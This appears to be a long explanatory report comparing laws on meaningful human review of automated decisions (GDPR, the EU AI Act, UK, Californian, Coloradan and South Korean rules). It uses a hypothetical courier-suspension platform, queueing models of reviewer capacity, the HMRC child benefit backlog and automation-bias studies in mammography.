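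People may not ask for a review because they don't know they can, assume the system is right, or lack the time or language skills to write an appeal. A courier might also worry about annoying the platform. Colorado's August draft tried to lower some of these barriers by requiring a clearly labelled link in the notice and a process that has as few steps as possible and doesn't require a new user account. It also prohibited retaliation.

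The DSA makes online platforms publish some of the figures needed to study this. With exceptions for small companies, they must report how many complaints they received, the grounds for them, the median time to a decision and how many of their decisions they reversed. Platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must also report how many people they assign to content moderation in each official EU language, along with those people's qualifications, training and support.

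A reader can use these reports to spot a platform with many complaints in Polish and very few Polish-speaking moderators. It is harder to work out how much time reviewers spend on each complaint, because the same staff may also make the original moderation decisions. The reversal rate covers only users who complained, so it has the same limits as the insurance figures. A platform could better estimate how often its decisions are wrong by having reviewers also examine a random sample of those nobody had challenged.

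### When thousands ask at once

The delivery platform's four reviewers can handle the 100 requests they receive on a normal day. If a faulty update makes the system suspend an extra 11,000 workers a day for three days, 33,000 people have good grounds to object. At the usual rate of one in ten, they would send 3,300 requests. The rate could easily rise, because couriers talk to each other, a union may circulate a template letter, and people are less likely to accept a suspension when they see that thousands of others have the same problem. If half of the 33,000 asked for a review, the platform would receive 16,500 requests, far more than four reviewers could handle.

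A platform that reviews cases before decisions take effect also faces a surge, but its reviewers see the strange flags as they arrive. With review on request, the first sign of the fault may come days later, after the system has suspended thousands of people and some of them have worked out how to complain. The GDPR allows more time to respond when there are many requests, so the wait could then grow to three months if regulators accept a surge that the organisation itself caused as a reason for delay.

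Reading 16,500 files is also the wrong remedy when the decisions share a fault that engineers can correct at the source. Colorado's August draft partly allowed for this by letting a review consist of correcting the system and rerunning the decision, although somebody would still have to check that the corrected results made sense.

But the draft's provisions on review covered only the person who had asked for one. They didn't require a deployer that found a fault in one case to reopen the same decision for everyone else. If 16,500 of the 33,000 workers didn't request a review, the platform could answer every request correctly and on time and still leave those 16,500 suspended.

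## Why the definitions differ, shown on one case

Suppose the delivery platform responds to its incident by requiring a reviewer to confirm every suspension. Its 40 reviewers can spend only 72 seconds on each of the 12,000 accounts flagged in a day. The reviewer sees the fraud score and the delivery history and may refuse the suspension, and the account stays open until the reviewer clicks "confirm". The couriers are self-employed. The table shows how each law would probably treat that click if the platform operated where the law is in force.

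| Law | Does it apply to the platform? | The person's role | Would the quick confirmation satisfy it? | How sure is this reading? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU: GDPR, Article 22 | Yes | Take a real part in the decision | Probably not | Fairly sure. No minimum time exists, but a Dutch court made Uber prove that its team mattered |
| EU: AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | Not before 2 December 2027, and perhaps much later for an existing system | Monitor the system and step in | Not by itself. Somebody must also watch the system and be able to stop it | Unsure. Official guidelines are missing, and short suspensions are hard to classify |
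| EU: Platform Work Directive | Only where national law has adopted it | Take the decision | Probably not, though the literal wording might allow it | Moderately sure. No court has ruled |
| UK: UK GDPR, Articles 22A to 22D | Yes | Take a real part in the decision | Probably not, but automatic suspension can be lawful with safeguards | Fairly sure. The ICO's detailed criteria are still a draft |
| California: privacy regulations | From 1 January 2027 | Analyse the output with other relevant information | Only if reviewers really analyse the delivery history | Moderately sure. The outcome depends on what reviewers do in the time |
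| California: SB 947 | Probably not, because it protects employees. It starts on 1 July 2027 | Corroborate the output | Possibly, if the data matches the score | Fairly sure that it doesn't apply, unsure about the time |
| Colorado: SB 26-189 | Probably not, because it leaves out contractors. It starts on 1 January 2027 | Review on request | No. A check before suspension can't replace a later review | Fairly sure |
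| South Korea: AI Basic Act | Unclear | Manage and supervise the AI | Probably. The Act sets no test for individual cases | Unsure. The platform may be a user, not an operator |
| US federal agencies: M-25-21 | No, but it would cover a benefits agency with the same system | Oversee the system | Perhaps, and the agency could waive the requirement | Sure that the platform is outside, unsure about the time |

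None of these answers depends on the number alone. A reviewer might need only 72 seconds to review an account used for deliveries in two cities at once, but far longer to find out whether a late order was the courier's fault or the restaurant's.

The effort needed to disagree also matters. If a reviewer can confirm with one click but must write a justification to refuse, they may not finish writing it within the 72 seconds. The law firm DLA Piper's *Human Oversight in Automated Decision-Making* (2026) warns that in high-volume work this imbalance can quietly turn a tool that supports decisions into one that makes them.

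### What the person is there for

Legislators wrote these laws to solve different problems. The French law of 1978, the origin of Article 22, barred courts from leaving the assessment of human behaviour to a machine. It was meant to protect dignity, and Article 22 adds something like a fair hearing by giving people the right to state their view and contest the decision. By these standards, the platform wrongs a courier if it suspends her without considering her case, even if the fraud flag was correct.

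Senator Jerry McNerney, who wrote California's SB 947, appealed to the same idea when he said, "No worker should ever be fired or disciplined by a robo boss" (ITPro, *California bans firing by 'robo boss'*, 2026). But he also warned of errors and bias, and the Act that passed deals mostly with errors. It makes the employer corroborate the output and gives the employee a contact person and a description of their data, but no right to be heard before the decision.

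The EU's AI Act treats oversight more like a safety measure, because its stated aim is to reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. A deployer can then reasonably ask whether reviewers, alarms or a better model would prevent the most harm from wrongful suspensions. Someone who values a hearing for its own sake would not accept a better model as a substitute.

Colorado's 2024 AI law aimed to prevent algorithmic discrimination, but it never took effect. After sustained political and legal pressure, the state replaced it with a narrower law on documentation, notices, correction and human review, according to ColoradoBiz. The new law's purpose is closer to accountability. Under the text from the Colorado General Assembly, deployers must keep the records needed to show compliance for at least three years, so an investigator can reconstruct a hiring decision years later.

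Another aim is public trust, which privacy regulators from around the world listed with accountability and reliability as a benefit of oversight in the Global Privacy Assembly's *Resolution on meaningful human oversight of decisions involving AI systems* (2025). Trust is the easiest of these aims to serve badly, because couriers who don't know about the 72 seconds may feel reassured that a person confirms every suspension.

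### Whom the law binds

A law can regulate the company that builds a system, the company that uses it, or an employer in its dealings with employees. That choice determines whether anyone who controls the reviewers' workload has a duty to the couriers.

A provider can add a stop button and a clear explanation of each score, but it usually can't decide how many reviewers the platform hires or how the platform measures their productivity. DLA Piper points out that these conditions largely determine whether oversight works. The EU therefore gives deployers, such as the platform, duties of their own. Colorado also requires developers to give deployers instructions for human review where it applies.

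South Korea puts most of the responsibility on companies that develop AI or offer it as a service. In *South Korea's AI Act designed to be all roar, no bite*, the privacy lawyer Kyoungsic Min describes a provision in the September 2025 draft decree that would have exempted companies using the AI from taking separate measures once the developer had met its obligations. A platform that bought its fraud system could then have pointed to the supplier's compliance, even though the supplier had no say in the 72 seconds.

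California's record shows how a group can drop out of a law. In 2025 the legislature passed Senate Bill 7, an earlier No Robo Bosses Act that would have covered independent contractors, according to National Law Review's *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace*. A coalition led by the California Chamber of Commerce objected that the bill treated contractors as employees, calling this "a troubling precedent", according to Law360's *Calif. Legislators OK Requiring Oversight Of Workplace AI*.

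Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed that bill, but *Calif. Gov. Vetoes Regulation Of AI In Employment Decisions* (Elletson, 2025) reports different reasons. He called the restrictions "overly broad" and objected to making businesses send notices about "even the most innocuous tools". He also thought that limiting the use of customer ratings could stop companies from rewarding good workers.

Business opposition therefore seems more likely than the veto to explain why "workers" and "deactivation" were removed from SB 947, though this is an inference. The signed text on GovBuddy still mentions a "deactivation decision" in its rule on the burden of proof. A courier's lawyer could quote it, but the same sentence ends with "disciplinary or termination decision", so "deactivation" looks like a leftover from an earlier version.

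According to the law firm Littler, California's privacy regulations still cover these couriers and apply to assigning work as well as to termination. Newsom had cited the then pending regulations as a reason to wait before passing a new employment law. For contractors, they are now the more important of the two.

### What triggers the duty

Article 22 and its UK counterpart start from a decision's effect on a person. This catches harmful decisions in any industry, but the platform may not know how serious the effect is. A three-day suspension could leave one courier unable to pay rent but barely affect another who delivers twice a month. According to the legal blog Inside Privacy, the ICO's draft guidance addresses this by encouraging organisations to give everyone the safeguards unless they can accurately identify who is significantly affected.

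The AI Act starts from the system's intended use, which the provider and deployer can check before any courier signs up, but somebody has to maintain the list of covered uses. South Korea also works from listed areas, and its government had the power to add more by decree. Min reports that the science ministry chose not to do so in its draft, and reads this as reluctance to expand oversight. The ministry might also have wanted experience with the first list before extending it, but either way platform workers are not covered until the government adds them.

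Colorado's law covers AI systems used in listed sectors if they have enough influence on a decision, but it exempts certain activities, including fraud prevention. The platform's reason for using the system could therefore matter as much as the system's effect on couriers.

Small changes to the definition that triggers the rules can determine whether the reviewer's work matters. Under the wider definition in the California Privacy Protection Agency's *Proposed Text of Regulations* (2024), the platform's fraud score would probably have triggered the rules however carefully a reviewer used it. Under the final version, whether the rules apply depends mainly on what the reviewer does in the 72 seconds.

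### Prohibition or permission

Laws with similar tests for what counts as a real review still differ on what should happen when a decision is made without one. The UK moved "from a prohibition with exceptions to a right of challenge with safeguards", according to the ICO, as quoted by Inside Privacy.

Besides the restrictions on sensitive data, an organisation can't base automated decisions on a "recognised legitimate interest", a category of public-interest purposes that the UK has approved in advance for other uses of personal data. The platform would need another legal basis for its suspensions.

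The UK approach makes it easier for platforms to admit that software makes the decisions. A platform in the EU has a strong incentive to insist that its hurried reviewers decide, because admitting otherwise could make the suspensions unlawful. A UK platform can instead send the required notices and use its reviewers for couriers who object. That is more honest than presenting 12,000 clicks as human decisions, and may be a better use of the reviewers' time, but couriers who never object get no review. The ICO's findings on recruitment suggest that many employers haven't been this open, since they still described their tools as decision support.

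South Korea also chose to be permissive, but more openly for the sake of industry. Min argues that the government put industrial promotion so far ahead of regulation that the Act's controls became largely symbolic. He notes that the government renamed the Act's central body from the "National AI Committee" to the "National AI Strategy Committee". Ministry documents also described the grace period on fines as having an "effect identical to a regulatory moratorium".

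The ministry's own words are stronger evidence than the new name. Min's opinion piece was about a draft, though, and a grace period delays fines without removing the duties. He expects real oversight of AI in South Korea to come from its data protection law, which has an established enforcement agency. If he is right, a suspended courier in Seoul should look to that law first.

Newsom's veto in California and Colorado's rewrite of its AI law show similar pressure in the United States. Both states kept a role for people but reduced the number of organisations or decisions covered. The European Commission's proposal to turn Article 22 of the GDPR into a list of permitted cases would bring EU law somewhat closer to UK law.

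### Gates and switches

A person can be essential to each decision or stand outside the process with the power to correct it. Baum and Laux (2026) argue in *Constitutive vs. Corrective* that this causal distinction is clearer than the usual one between people "in" and "on" the loop.

They define a person as in the loop if the process cannot produce an effective decision without that person's contribution. They call this role constitutive and compare it to a gate. A person is on the loop if the process produces decisions by default, but the person can prevent, change or override a decision or the process itself. This role is corrective, like a switch.

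A small change to the platform's software could turn the reviewer from a gate into a switch. At present, the reviewer is a gate because an account stays open until they approve the suspension. If the platform instead gave the reviewer 72 seconds to object and then suspended the account automatically, the reviewer would be a switch, even though they would see the same screen for the same time. The platform would then find it much harder to claim, under the Platform Work Directive, that a human being had made the decision.

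A person in a corrective role can act at different times. They might watch suspensions live, study the logs each week and adjust the threshold, or set a daily limit on suspensions in advance. Baum and Laux point out that only live intervention can change a particular decision before it takes effect. Review on request doesn't fit neatly into this scheme, because it can reverse a decision after it has taken effect.

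They also ask whether a person's judgement is independent of the system, meaning that the person could in principle have reached it by other means. A fraud reviewer who phones the restaurant probably could. One who has spent years learning from the system's flags may have come to judge fraud by the same patterns, and will then tend to miss what the system misses, which extra time would not fully fix.

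Article 22 of the GDPR seems to call for a gate, while Article 14 of the EU AI Act calls for people who are prepared and able to intervene effectively. Baum and Laux argue that a well-implemented switch under Article 14 may protect people better than the gate Article 22 appears to require, since a person who must approve every decision can still do so without thinking.

In an incident like the platform's, halting the system could protect more couriers than reviewing each suspension. Suppose a faulty update produces 11,000 false flags a day, spread evenly over 24 hours. If the system suspends accounts automatically and an overseer notices the jump and halts it after three hours, the system will have wrongly suspended 1,375 couriers. If hurried reviewers instead confirm each suspension and catch three in ten false flags, a rate invented for this comparison, they would wrongly suspend 7,700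 couriers in a day. They would need to catch seven in eight to match the overseer.

The result reverses during a real wave of fraud. If 600 of the 12,000 flags are mistakes scattered among correct ones, an overseer who watches the totals will think the system is working properly, and all 600 couriers will lose their accounts. The same hurried reviewers would save 180 of those accounts.

A gate has another advantage that doesn't depend on the reviewer's skill. If nobody gets to a case, the courier keeps working, whereas a switch would leave them suspended. The platform gives up much of this protection when it tells reviewers to put clearing the queue above everything else.

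The comparison between the two articles is also uneven, because it sets good oversight under Article 14 against rubber-stamp review under Article 22. Regulators and the Amsterdam court have read Article 22 as requiring more than a person's presence. Baum and Laux limit their claim to the articles' wording, and their argument is conceptual, with no new data on which arrangement catches more errors. Their claim holds when a fault affects thousands of cases and reviewers approve decisions without examining them. It does not show that Article 14 protects an individual courier better than a careful review under Article 22 does.

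Not all of Article 14 fits the corrective role, either. Where its two-person rule applies, the deployer may not act on a remote biometric match until two people have confirmed it. Those two people are gates under Baum and Laux's own definition. This doesn't refute their account, since they say they are not trying to explain the Act's own terms, but it means that oversight under the AI Act doesn't always mean standing outside the decision.

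In the EU, the platform may eventually have to satisfy both articles, and it could ask the same employee to approve suspensions and watch for faults. Baum and Laux think the oversight design should address this problem, because people who run a process find it hard to view it critically. They suggest adding an independent overseer at another level, or tools that show where the reviewer's judgement differs from an independent benchmark. A reviewer with 300 files to clear in a day may notice that the flags look odd, but has little chance to find out whether the other 39 reviewers are seeing the same thing.

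### The privacy regulators' common criteria

In its September 2025 resolution, the Global Privacy Assembly, a group of data protection and privacy authorities, tried to agree on what makes oversight meaningful despite these differences. Canada's privacy commissioner submitted the text with 13 co-sponsors, including authorities from France, Ireland, Hong Kong and South Korea. The US Federal Trade Commission abstained.

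The regulators list six considerations:

- **Agency:** the overseer can act independently, without fear of repercussions.
- **Clarity of role:** the overseer knows whether the task is to assess a decision, respond to a recommendation or treat the output as one input among many.
- **Knowledge and expertise:** the overseer can evaluate the decision and knows when the system needs extra scrutiny.
- **Resources:** these include sufficient time, a reasonable workload, relevant data and, where appropriate, contact with the person affected.
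- **Timing and effectiveness:** the overseer can act before the person feels the effects.
- **Evaluation and accountability:** the organisation judges overseers on their diligence, and remains responsible for the decision.

The platform's quick confirmation is well timed, because the account is still open, but poorly resourced. A workload of 300 files a day is hard to call reasonable and leaves no time to contact a courier. Colorado's review on request can give a reviewer plenty of time, but it usually starts after the harm is done.

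The regulators want overseers to document their decisions, particularly when they reject the system's output, so that the organisation can find patterns of error. In a surge, at 72 seconds a file, this creates the imbalance that DLA Piper warns about, because rejecting the output takes more work than confirming it. The platform could reduce the imbalance by asking reviewers for an equally short reason when they confirm a suspension.

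The resolution also says that meaningful oversight may be impossible when a system makes too many decisions too quickly for anyone to monitor each one, and that organisations should then consider alternatives, such as analysing samples. For the platform, sampling might be a better way to find a fault than having reviewers click through 12,000 cases. But the suspensions nobody checked would still not count as human decisions under the UK rules or the Platform Work Directive.

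The regulators' wording also combines roles that national laws separate. The regulators distinguish oversight, which runs throughout the process, from review after a person objects, but they treat review as part of oversight. They also call a decision fully automated if it lacks sufficient and meaningful "oversight", whereas the UK statute uses the word "involvement". "Oversight" therefore covers both the gate and the switch, in Baum and Laux's terms.

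DLA Piper sees the AI Act and data protection law converging on practical expectations, and the six considerations support that view. Almost everyone agrees that a reviewer needs time, information and authority. The resolution urges organisations to act but creates no penalty. It leaves national law to decide which decisions need a reviewer, whether an organisation may automate the rest, how much time is enough and what happens if a reviewer doesn't get it.

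Its sponsors also control only some of the relevant laws. The South Korean co-sponsor was the Personal Information Protection Commission, but the science ministry drafted the decree under the AI Basic Act. A privacy regulator can apply the common criteria when it interprets data protection law, but it can't add a staffing requirement to another ministry's AI law or bring self-employed couriers back into California's SB 947.

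## How many cases a review team can handle in a surge

The laws leave deployers to work out for themselves how many reviewers they need. The basic calculation takes four numbers: the cases the system produces in a day, the share that goes to a reviewer, the number of reviewers, and the cases each reviewer completes in a day. The first two multiplied together give the day's work, and the last two give the team's review capacity. Utilisation is the work divided by the capacity:

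utilisation = (daily cases × share reviewed) ÷ (reviewers × daily cases per reviewer)

A queue is stable only if utilisation stays below 1. *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction* (Singh, Srikantha and Lakhanpal, 2026) gives this condition for a team with several reviewers. At 1 or above, the backlog has no stable limit.

*Flow-by-Flow* (2026), a paper on AI output in fields where errors have serious consequences, expresses the same limit in terms of time. For every output to get a proper review, the number of outputs multiplied by the time each review takes can't exceed the time reviewers have. A team over that limit must spend less time on each case, leave some cases unreviewed, or let people wait.

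The condition concerns averages. A team can spend a day above 1 and recover, provided that later days leave it enough spare capacity.

### Why waits grow before the limit

Cases arrive unevenly, and some take longer than others. A reviewer who is idle at ten o'clock can't use that time on the six cases that arrive at eleven. The closer a team's workload is to its capacity, the more likely the team is to still be working through one cluster of cases when the next arrives.

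A classical result, the Pollaczek–Khinchine formula, gives the average wait when cases arrive at random and a single reviewer takes them one at a time. Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, use it for teams that check AI output:

average wait = [utilisation ÷ (1 − utilisation)] × [(1 + variability) ÷ 2] × average review time

Variability here is the variance of review times divided by the square of their average. If it equals 1 and reviews average 12 minutes, a case waits 12 minutes at a utilisation of 0.5 and an hour at 0.83. At 0.95 it waits nearly four hours, and at 0.99 almost 20 working hours, or more than three of the delivery platform's six-hour review days. If every review took exactly 12 minutes, these waits would halve.

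Waits are much shorter when a large team shares one queue, because somebody is usually about to finish a case. With 40 reviewers working at 0.83 of capacity, the average wait would be under two minutes if flags arrived at random during working hours. The platform could therefore go for months without a visible queue and conclude that it had plenty of reviewers, even though it could handle only 200 more cases a day.

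Even a stable queue can be too slow. *SARC* (2026), a framework for governing AI agents, models the human oversight required by Article 14 of the EU's AI Act as a queue with several operators. It treats oversight as ineffective if the expected wait exceeds the time someone has to undo the action without growing costs. If no operator can respond within that time, the system must treat the action as refused. On the delivery platform, an account would then stay open.

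### Three days at 12,000 flags

The platform's 40 reviewers can each complete 30 reviews a day, or 1,200 in total. If every flag goes to a reviewer, utilisation is 0.83 on a normal day and 10 during the incident.

Each day of the incident adds 10,800 cases to the backlog, which reaches 32,400 after three days. When flags fall back to 1,000 a day, the team can do 200 extra reviews a day, so clearing the backlog takes 162 days even if the team works weekends.

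If reviewers take cases in order of arrival, nobody has to wait 162 days. The last account flagged in the incident has 32,400 cases ahead of it, which take 27 days to review. But this also delays people who had nothing to do with the incident. A courier flagged on an ordinary day four weeks later would still wait about three weeks. If reviewers instead take each day's new cases first, people flagged later get an answer the same day, but some accounts from the incident wait 162 days.

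Suspending accounts before review could cost an innocent courier 27 days' earnings, but reviewing first could leave a fraudster on the platform for 27 more days.

The platform would need 400 reviewers to review all 12,000 flags on the day they arrive without cutting each review to 72 seconds. It is unlikely to find and train another 360 people overnight.

### Which number matters most

The table changes one assumption at a time and keeps the others fixed. Changes to review time or the share of cases reviewed apply on normal days as well as during the incident.

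| Assumption | Backlog after the incident | Days to clear it |
|---|---|---|
| Original figures | 32,400 | 162 |
| A review takes 6 minutes | 28,800 | 21 |
| A review takes 10 minutes | 31,680 | 72 |
| A review takes 14 minutes | 32,914 | 1,152 |
| A review takes 15 minutes | 33,120 | Never |
| The incident lasts 1 day | 10,800 | 54 |
| The incident lasts 6 days | 64,800 | 324 |
| Reviewers see half the flags | 14,400 | 21 |
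| Reviewers see a tenth of the flags | Almost none | Almost none |

An incident that lasts twice as long leaves twice the backlog, which takes twice as long to clear. Review time hardly changes the size of the backlog but greatly affects how long it takes to clear, because that depends on the small gap between the team's capacity and ordinary demand. At 14 minutes a case, the team has fewer than 29 spare reviews a day and needs more than three years to clear the backlog. At 14.4 minutes it has no spare reviews, so the backlog would become permanent if reviews took a fifth longer than the platform estimated.

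Halving the share of cases reviewed clears the queue as fast as halving the time per review, because both halve the reviewers' total work. But halving the share leaves half of the flagged couriers without a review, while halving the time gives all of them a shorter review, in which the reviewer may miss more mistakes.

Of the three, only reducing the share of flags reviewed can plausibly prevent a backlog in a twelvefold surge. If reviewers see a tenth of the flags, they can keep up and still spend 12 minutes on each, but the platform has to decide what happens to the other 10,800 accounts each day.

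### Sending fewer cases to reviewers

Much of the research on when a system should hand a case to a person has assigned each handover a fixed penalty. *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation* (Lykouris, 2024) added the delay that handovers cause when reviewers are busy. Its algorithm weighs that delay against the losses from posts that nobody reviews. Several papers from 2026 also account for the queue.

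Singh and colleagues use conformal prediction, a method that lists the plausible answers for a case, given a chosen maximum error rate. For a fraud flag, the list could contain "fraud", "not fraud", both or neither. The system acts on the answer if there is only one, and otherwise sends the case to a person.

Across 15 public datasets, including ones on card fraud, loan defaults and hospital readmissions, the method sent an average of 38.3% of cases to a person. This was with an error allowance of 10%, applied separately to the rare and common outcomes. A more cautious version sent 71.9%. Even the lower share would give the delivery platform's team 4,596 cases a day during the incident, a utilisation of 3.8.

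Singh and colleagues propose raising the error allowance when a team has too little capacity. Fewer cases then have two plausible answers, so the system decides more cases alone, but its guarantee is weaker. At an allowance of 10%, the list of plausible answers should leave out "not fraud" for no more than about one in ten innocent couriers. At 20%, that limit rises to about one in five.

Singh and colleagues measured the shares of cases sent to people, but for the queue they offered only an equation and a proposed adjustment. They did not simulate the queue or test the adjustment, and no human reviewers took part. Raising the allowance far enough could also make the number of handovers rise again, because it produces more empty lists, which their rule also sends to a person.

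Singh and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee also assumes new cases resemble those used to set up the method. A faulty update could break that assumption when the platform most needs the guarantee.

In *Operating Imperfect AI*, Wang and Rachev (2026) model a team of reviewers working in parallel and a system whose reliability changes over time. In their model, a case should go to a person if the expected cost of letting the system decide is at least the cost of the review plus that of the delay it causes for everyone else. They prove that the best threshold for sending a case to a reviewer rises as the backlog grows, because the cost of delay grows too.

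If the system becomes less reliable, the same risk score means a greater chance of a mistake, so the threshold for human review should fall. This is proved for cases where the extra risk outweighs the extra congestion. A faulty update may therefore call for sending a larger share of cases to people, whereas a real wave of fraud calls for sending a smaller share.

In the model, the controller always knows how reliable the system is, but the delivery platform may not. If the platform mistakes a fault for a wave of fraud, it will reduce review when more is needed.

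Wang and Rachev also prove that if the cases an organisation considers too risky to automate exceed its review team's capacity on average over the long run, no rule can both keep the organisation within its safety standard and keep the queue finite.

If the delivery platform reviews every flag, one three-day incident a year brings its average to about 1,090 flags a day, which is within its capacity of 1,200. Two incidents raise the average to about 1,181. Three raise it to about 1,271, which exceeds capacity, so the backlog from one year would never clear before the next. Even with one incident a year, when average volume is below capacity, the backlog takes more than five months to clear.

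These proofs assume that reviewers are always right and never tire. The paper's numbers come from a simulation with invented inputs, so they are best read as an illustration. In the simulation, a fixed threshold led to severe errors in about 41% of cases, and a threshold that responded to both backlog and reliability cut this to 2.5%. The simulation section also wrongly gives the capacity of five reviewers who each handle 1.2 cases a minute as 7.5 cases a minute instead of 6.

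Fewer reviews also mean less information about how accurate the system is. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues, 2026) models a system that gets feedback on an answer only after an expert has reviewed the case. If the system overestimates its accuracy on one type of case, it stops sending that type to experts and gets no feedback to correct the estimate. The paper's rule guards against this by using a pessimistic estimate for types with few completed reviews, while still accounting for the burden of a longer queue.

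The paper proves limits on how much worse the rule can perform while it is still learning, and tests it on maths and medical questions with simulated experts who never make mistakes. Taking account of the queue helped when experts fell behind, and made no difference when they finished each case before the next arrived. For the delivery platform, this means that some accounts that look like clear fraud are still worth reviewing during a surge, because reviewers can learn about the system from them.

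### When a long queue changes what gets checked

In the papers on handing over cases, a software rule determines who sees each case. Bartolucci and Vivo study what the reviewers do. Their reviewer glances at an AI output, judges how likely it is to be wrong, and decides how long to check it. Checking makes an error less likely to get through but delays every case behind it in the queue.

They derive the point at which checking becomes worthwhile. A reviewer who weighs both costs will check an output only if the chance of an error is above this threshold:

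risk threshold = cost of reviewer time ÷ (checking skill × cost of a missed error)

Reviewer time becomes scarcer as the queue grows, so the risk threshold for review rises. Moderate-risk outputs then pass unchecked, and outputs above the threshold get less time than before.

In the paper's worked example, the number of arriving cases stays the same but a larger share of them is risky. Utilisation rises from 0.50 to 0.62, and the error probability above which an output gets checked rises from about 11% to 33%. An output with a 20% chance of being wrong therefore no longer gets checked. By the paper's formula, an output with a 50% chance of being wrong still gets checked, but the time spent on it falls by almost three-quarters.

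The reviewer knows that some unchecked outputs are wrong but lets them through because checking would hold up the others. This differs from automation bias, in which the reviewer trusts the machine too much. Training reviewers to be sceptical would not remove the pressure to keep cases moving.

The threshold also depends on whose losses are counted. If the delivery platform counts only its own, it may assign a low cost to a wrongful suspension, and halving the assumed cost of a missed error doubles the threshold when the cost of reviewer time stays the same. Fraudsters could also learn where the threshold lies and stay just below it. Bartolucci and Vivo suggest adding some randomness to the choice of cases in such settings.

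Their formula for the average wait also shows how reviews that are faster on average can lengthen the queue. In one example, a task takes about an hour to handle manually, with little variation. AI assistance cuts the average to 51 minutes, but a few errors are missed and come back as long repair jobs. When 0.6 tasks arrive per hour, the average wait is about 50 minutes with manual work and 60 minutes with AI, because the occasional long job delays every task behind it. AI gives the shorter wait only when more than roughly 0.76 tasks arrive per hour.

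The platform's 72-second reviews could have a similar problem. If one in four came back as a complaint needing a full 12-minute review, the average case would take 4.2 minutes of reviewers' time. Utilisation would rise from 1 to 3.5, but the daily count of completed reviews would look fine until the complaints arrived.

Bartolucci and Vivo derived all of this from a model, using illustrative numbers and no data from a real team. They treat the team as a single reviewer with a fixed amount of attention. Their formula for waiting times applies only when utilisation is below 1, so it describes how checking weakens as a team approaches its limit, but not the queue during an incident that pushes utilisation to 10.

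### A measured backlog at HMRC

HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), the UK's tax authority, had a real surge of this kind in 2025, when it used Home Office travel records to find child benefit recipients who seemed to have left the country. The data matching didn't use an AI score, but it produced a list of suspected cases for officials to resolve, much as the delivery platform's fraud system does.

According to *HMRC reinstates 17,000 frozen Child Benefit cases after checks error* (Dunton, 2026), HMRC tried the method on 200,000 recipients in 2024 and found 5,000 suspected cases. Between August and October 2025, it opened about 23,800 enquiries, nearly five times the number of suspected cases in the trial.

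The table uses figures that HMRC's chief executive, Marks (2026), gave to Parliament's Treasury Committee. The monthly numbers are the differences between his running totals, so they don't always add up exactly.

| Month | Closed that month | Found eligible | Found ineligible | Still open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | 8,800 | 8,300 | 400 | 12,000 |
| December 2025 | 2,000 | 2,000 | 0 | 10,000 |
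| January 2026 | 4,300 | 300 | 4,000 | 5,700 |
| February 2026 | 5,200 | 600 | 4,600 | 500 |

At the end of October, 20,800 enquiries were open, and it took about four months to clear nearly all of them. That is close to the platform's five months for 32,400 cases, but HMRC had stopped adding cases, whereas the platform's reviewers would also have to deal with 1,000 new flags a day.

In November, the busiest month, HMRC closed an average of about 440 cases per working day, just over a third of the platform's assumed capacity. Almost all of the people in those cases were still eligible. By then, HMRC had resumed checking payroll tax records to see whether people were working in the UK, a step it had dropped after the pilot. That check probably settled many cases at once, so the November rate may be a poor measure of how fast officials can examine individual files.

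In most of the cases closed in January and February, HMRC found people ineligible. According to Dunton, Marks told MPs in January that the people whose enquiries were still open had not replied to letters or calls, and that HMRC deemed them to have left the country. HMRC therefore probably closed many of these cases because no one replied, and closing a case for that reason takes an official much less time than weighing evidence.

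Lower-quality flags added to the work. HMRC confirmed 38% of the cases it investigated as ineligible, against 54% in the pilot, according to the National Audit Office's *HMRC’s use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026). The National Audit Office also found that more than 8,000 eligible people had their payments suspended without warning, so the review came too late to prevent harm to them.

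Morning Star's *HMRC scheme that wrongly cut child benefits did not ‘adequately consider’ impact* reports that the auditors linked the removal of the payroll check to a lack of experienced staff. If they were right, HMRC responded to the shortage by checking less, as Bartolucci and Vivo's model would predict. But one episode is not a test of the model, and HMRC's managers redesigned the process in advance, whereas the model describes reviewers adjusting to a queue.

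HMRC restarted the programme with fewer cases in March 2026. Marks reports that by 27 July HMRC had opened almost 4,100 enquiries and closed about 650. Under the revised process, people get at least a month to show that they are entitled to the benefit, and another month before HMRC considers stopping payments. A case can therefore stay open for months even if an official spends very little time on it.

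At the platform's assumed pace of twelve minutes per case, 40 reviewers would have finished all 23,800 HMRC enquiries in 20 days, so twelve minutes is probably too short for any review that involves asking the person for evidence. Content moderators in Wagner's research typically had far less time, a few seconds per item. At five seconds each, the platform's team would get through 12,000 flags in 25 minutes.

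HMRC's counts don't show how many minutes an official spent on each case. Waiting for an answer doesn't reduce capacity by itself, because a reviewer can work on other files in the meantime, but someone has to reopen and reread the file when the answer comes. If that adds three minutes to the platform's average review, the team can handle only 960 cases a day and falls behind even without an incident.

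## How well reviewers catch errors under load

A completed review protects a wrongly flagged courier only if the reviewer notices the error. Researchers usually measure how often people notice errors by showing them a system's output with some deliberate mistakes and counting the ones they miss.

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms using suggestions they believed came from an AI system. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, so the radiologists had reason to trust the system. Twelve of the next 40 were wrong.

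| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the very experienced radiologists got fewer than half of the misleading cases right. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, cautions against applying these figures directly to practice, partly because the AI system was simulated. The figures in the table also come from different sets of mammograms, so harder images may explain some of the gap.

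In *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026) avoided that second problem. Ten readers from the NHS screening programme read the same 60 mammograms twice, first alone and six weeks later with a commercial AI tool. For the 14 cancers that the tool missed, the median reader's detection rate fell from 71% alone to 39% with the tool. Eye-tracking showed that readers also fixed their gaze on these images slightly less often.

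When the tool wrongly marked a healthy breast, however, readers correctly cleared 39% of cases, up from 21% when they read alone. The delivery platform's reviewers see only accounts that the system has already flagged, so their task is closer to dismissing a false alarm than to finding a missed cancer. This result is mildly encouraging for the platform, though readers still failed to clear most of the false alarms. In the 2023 experiment, inexperienced radiologists were especially likely to follow the system when it made a case look more serious than it was.

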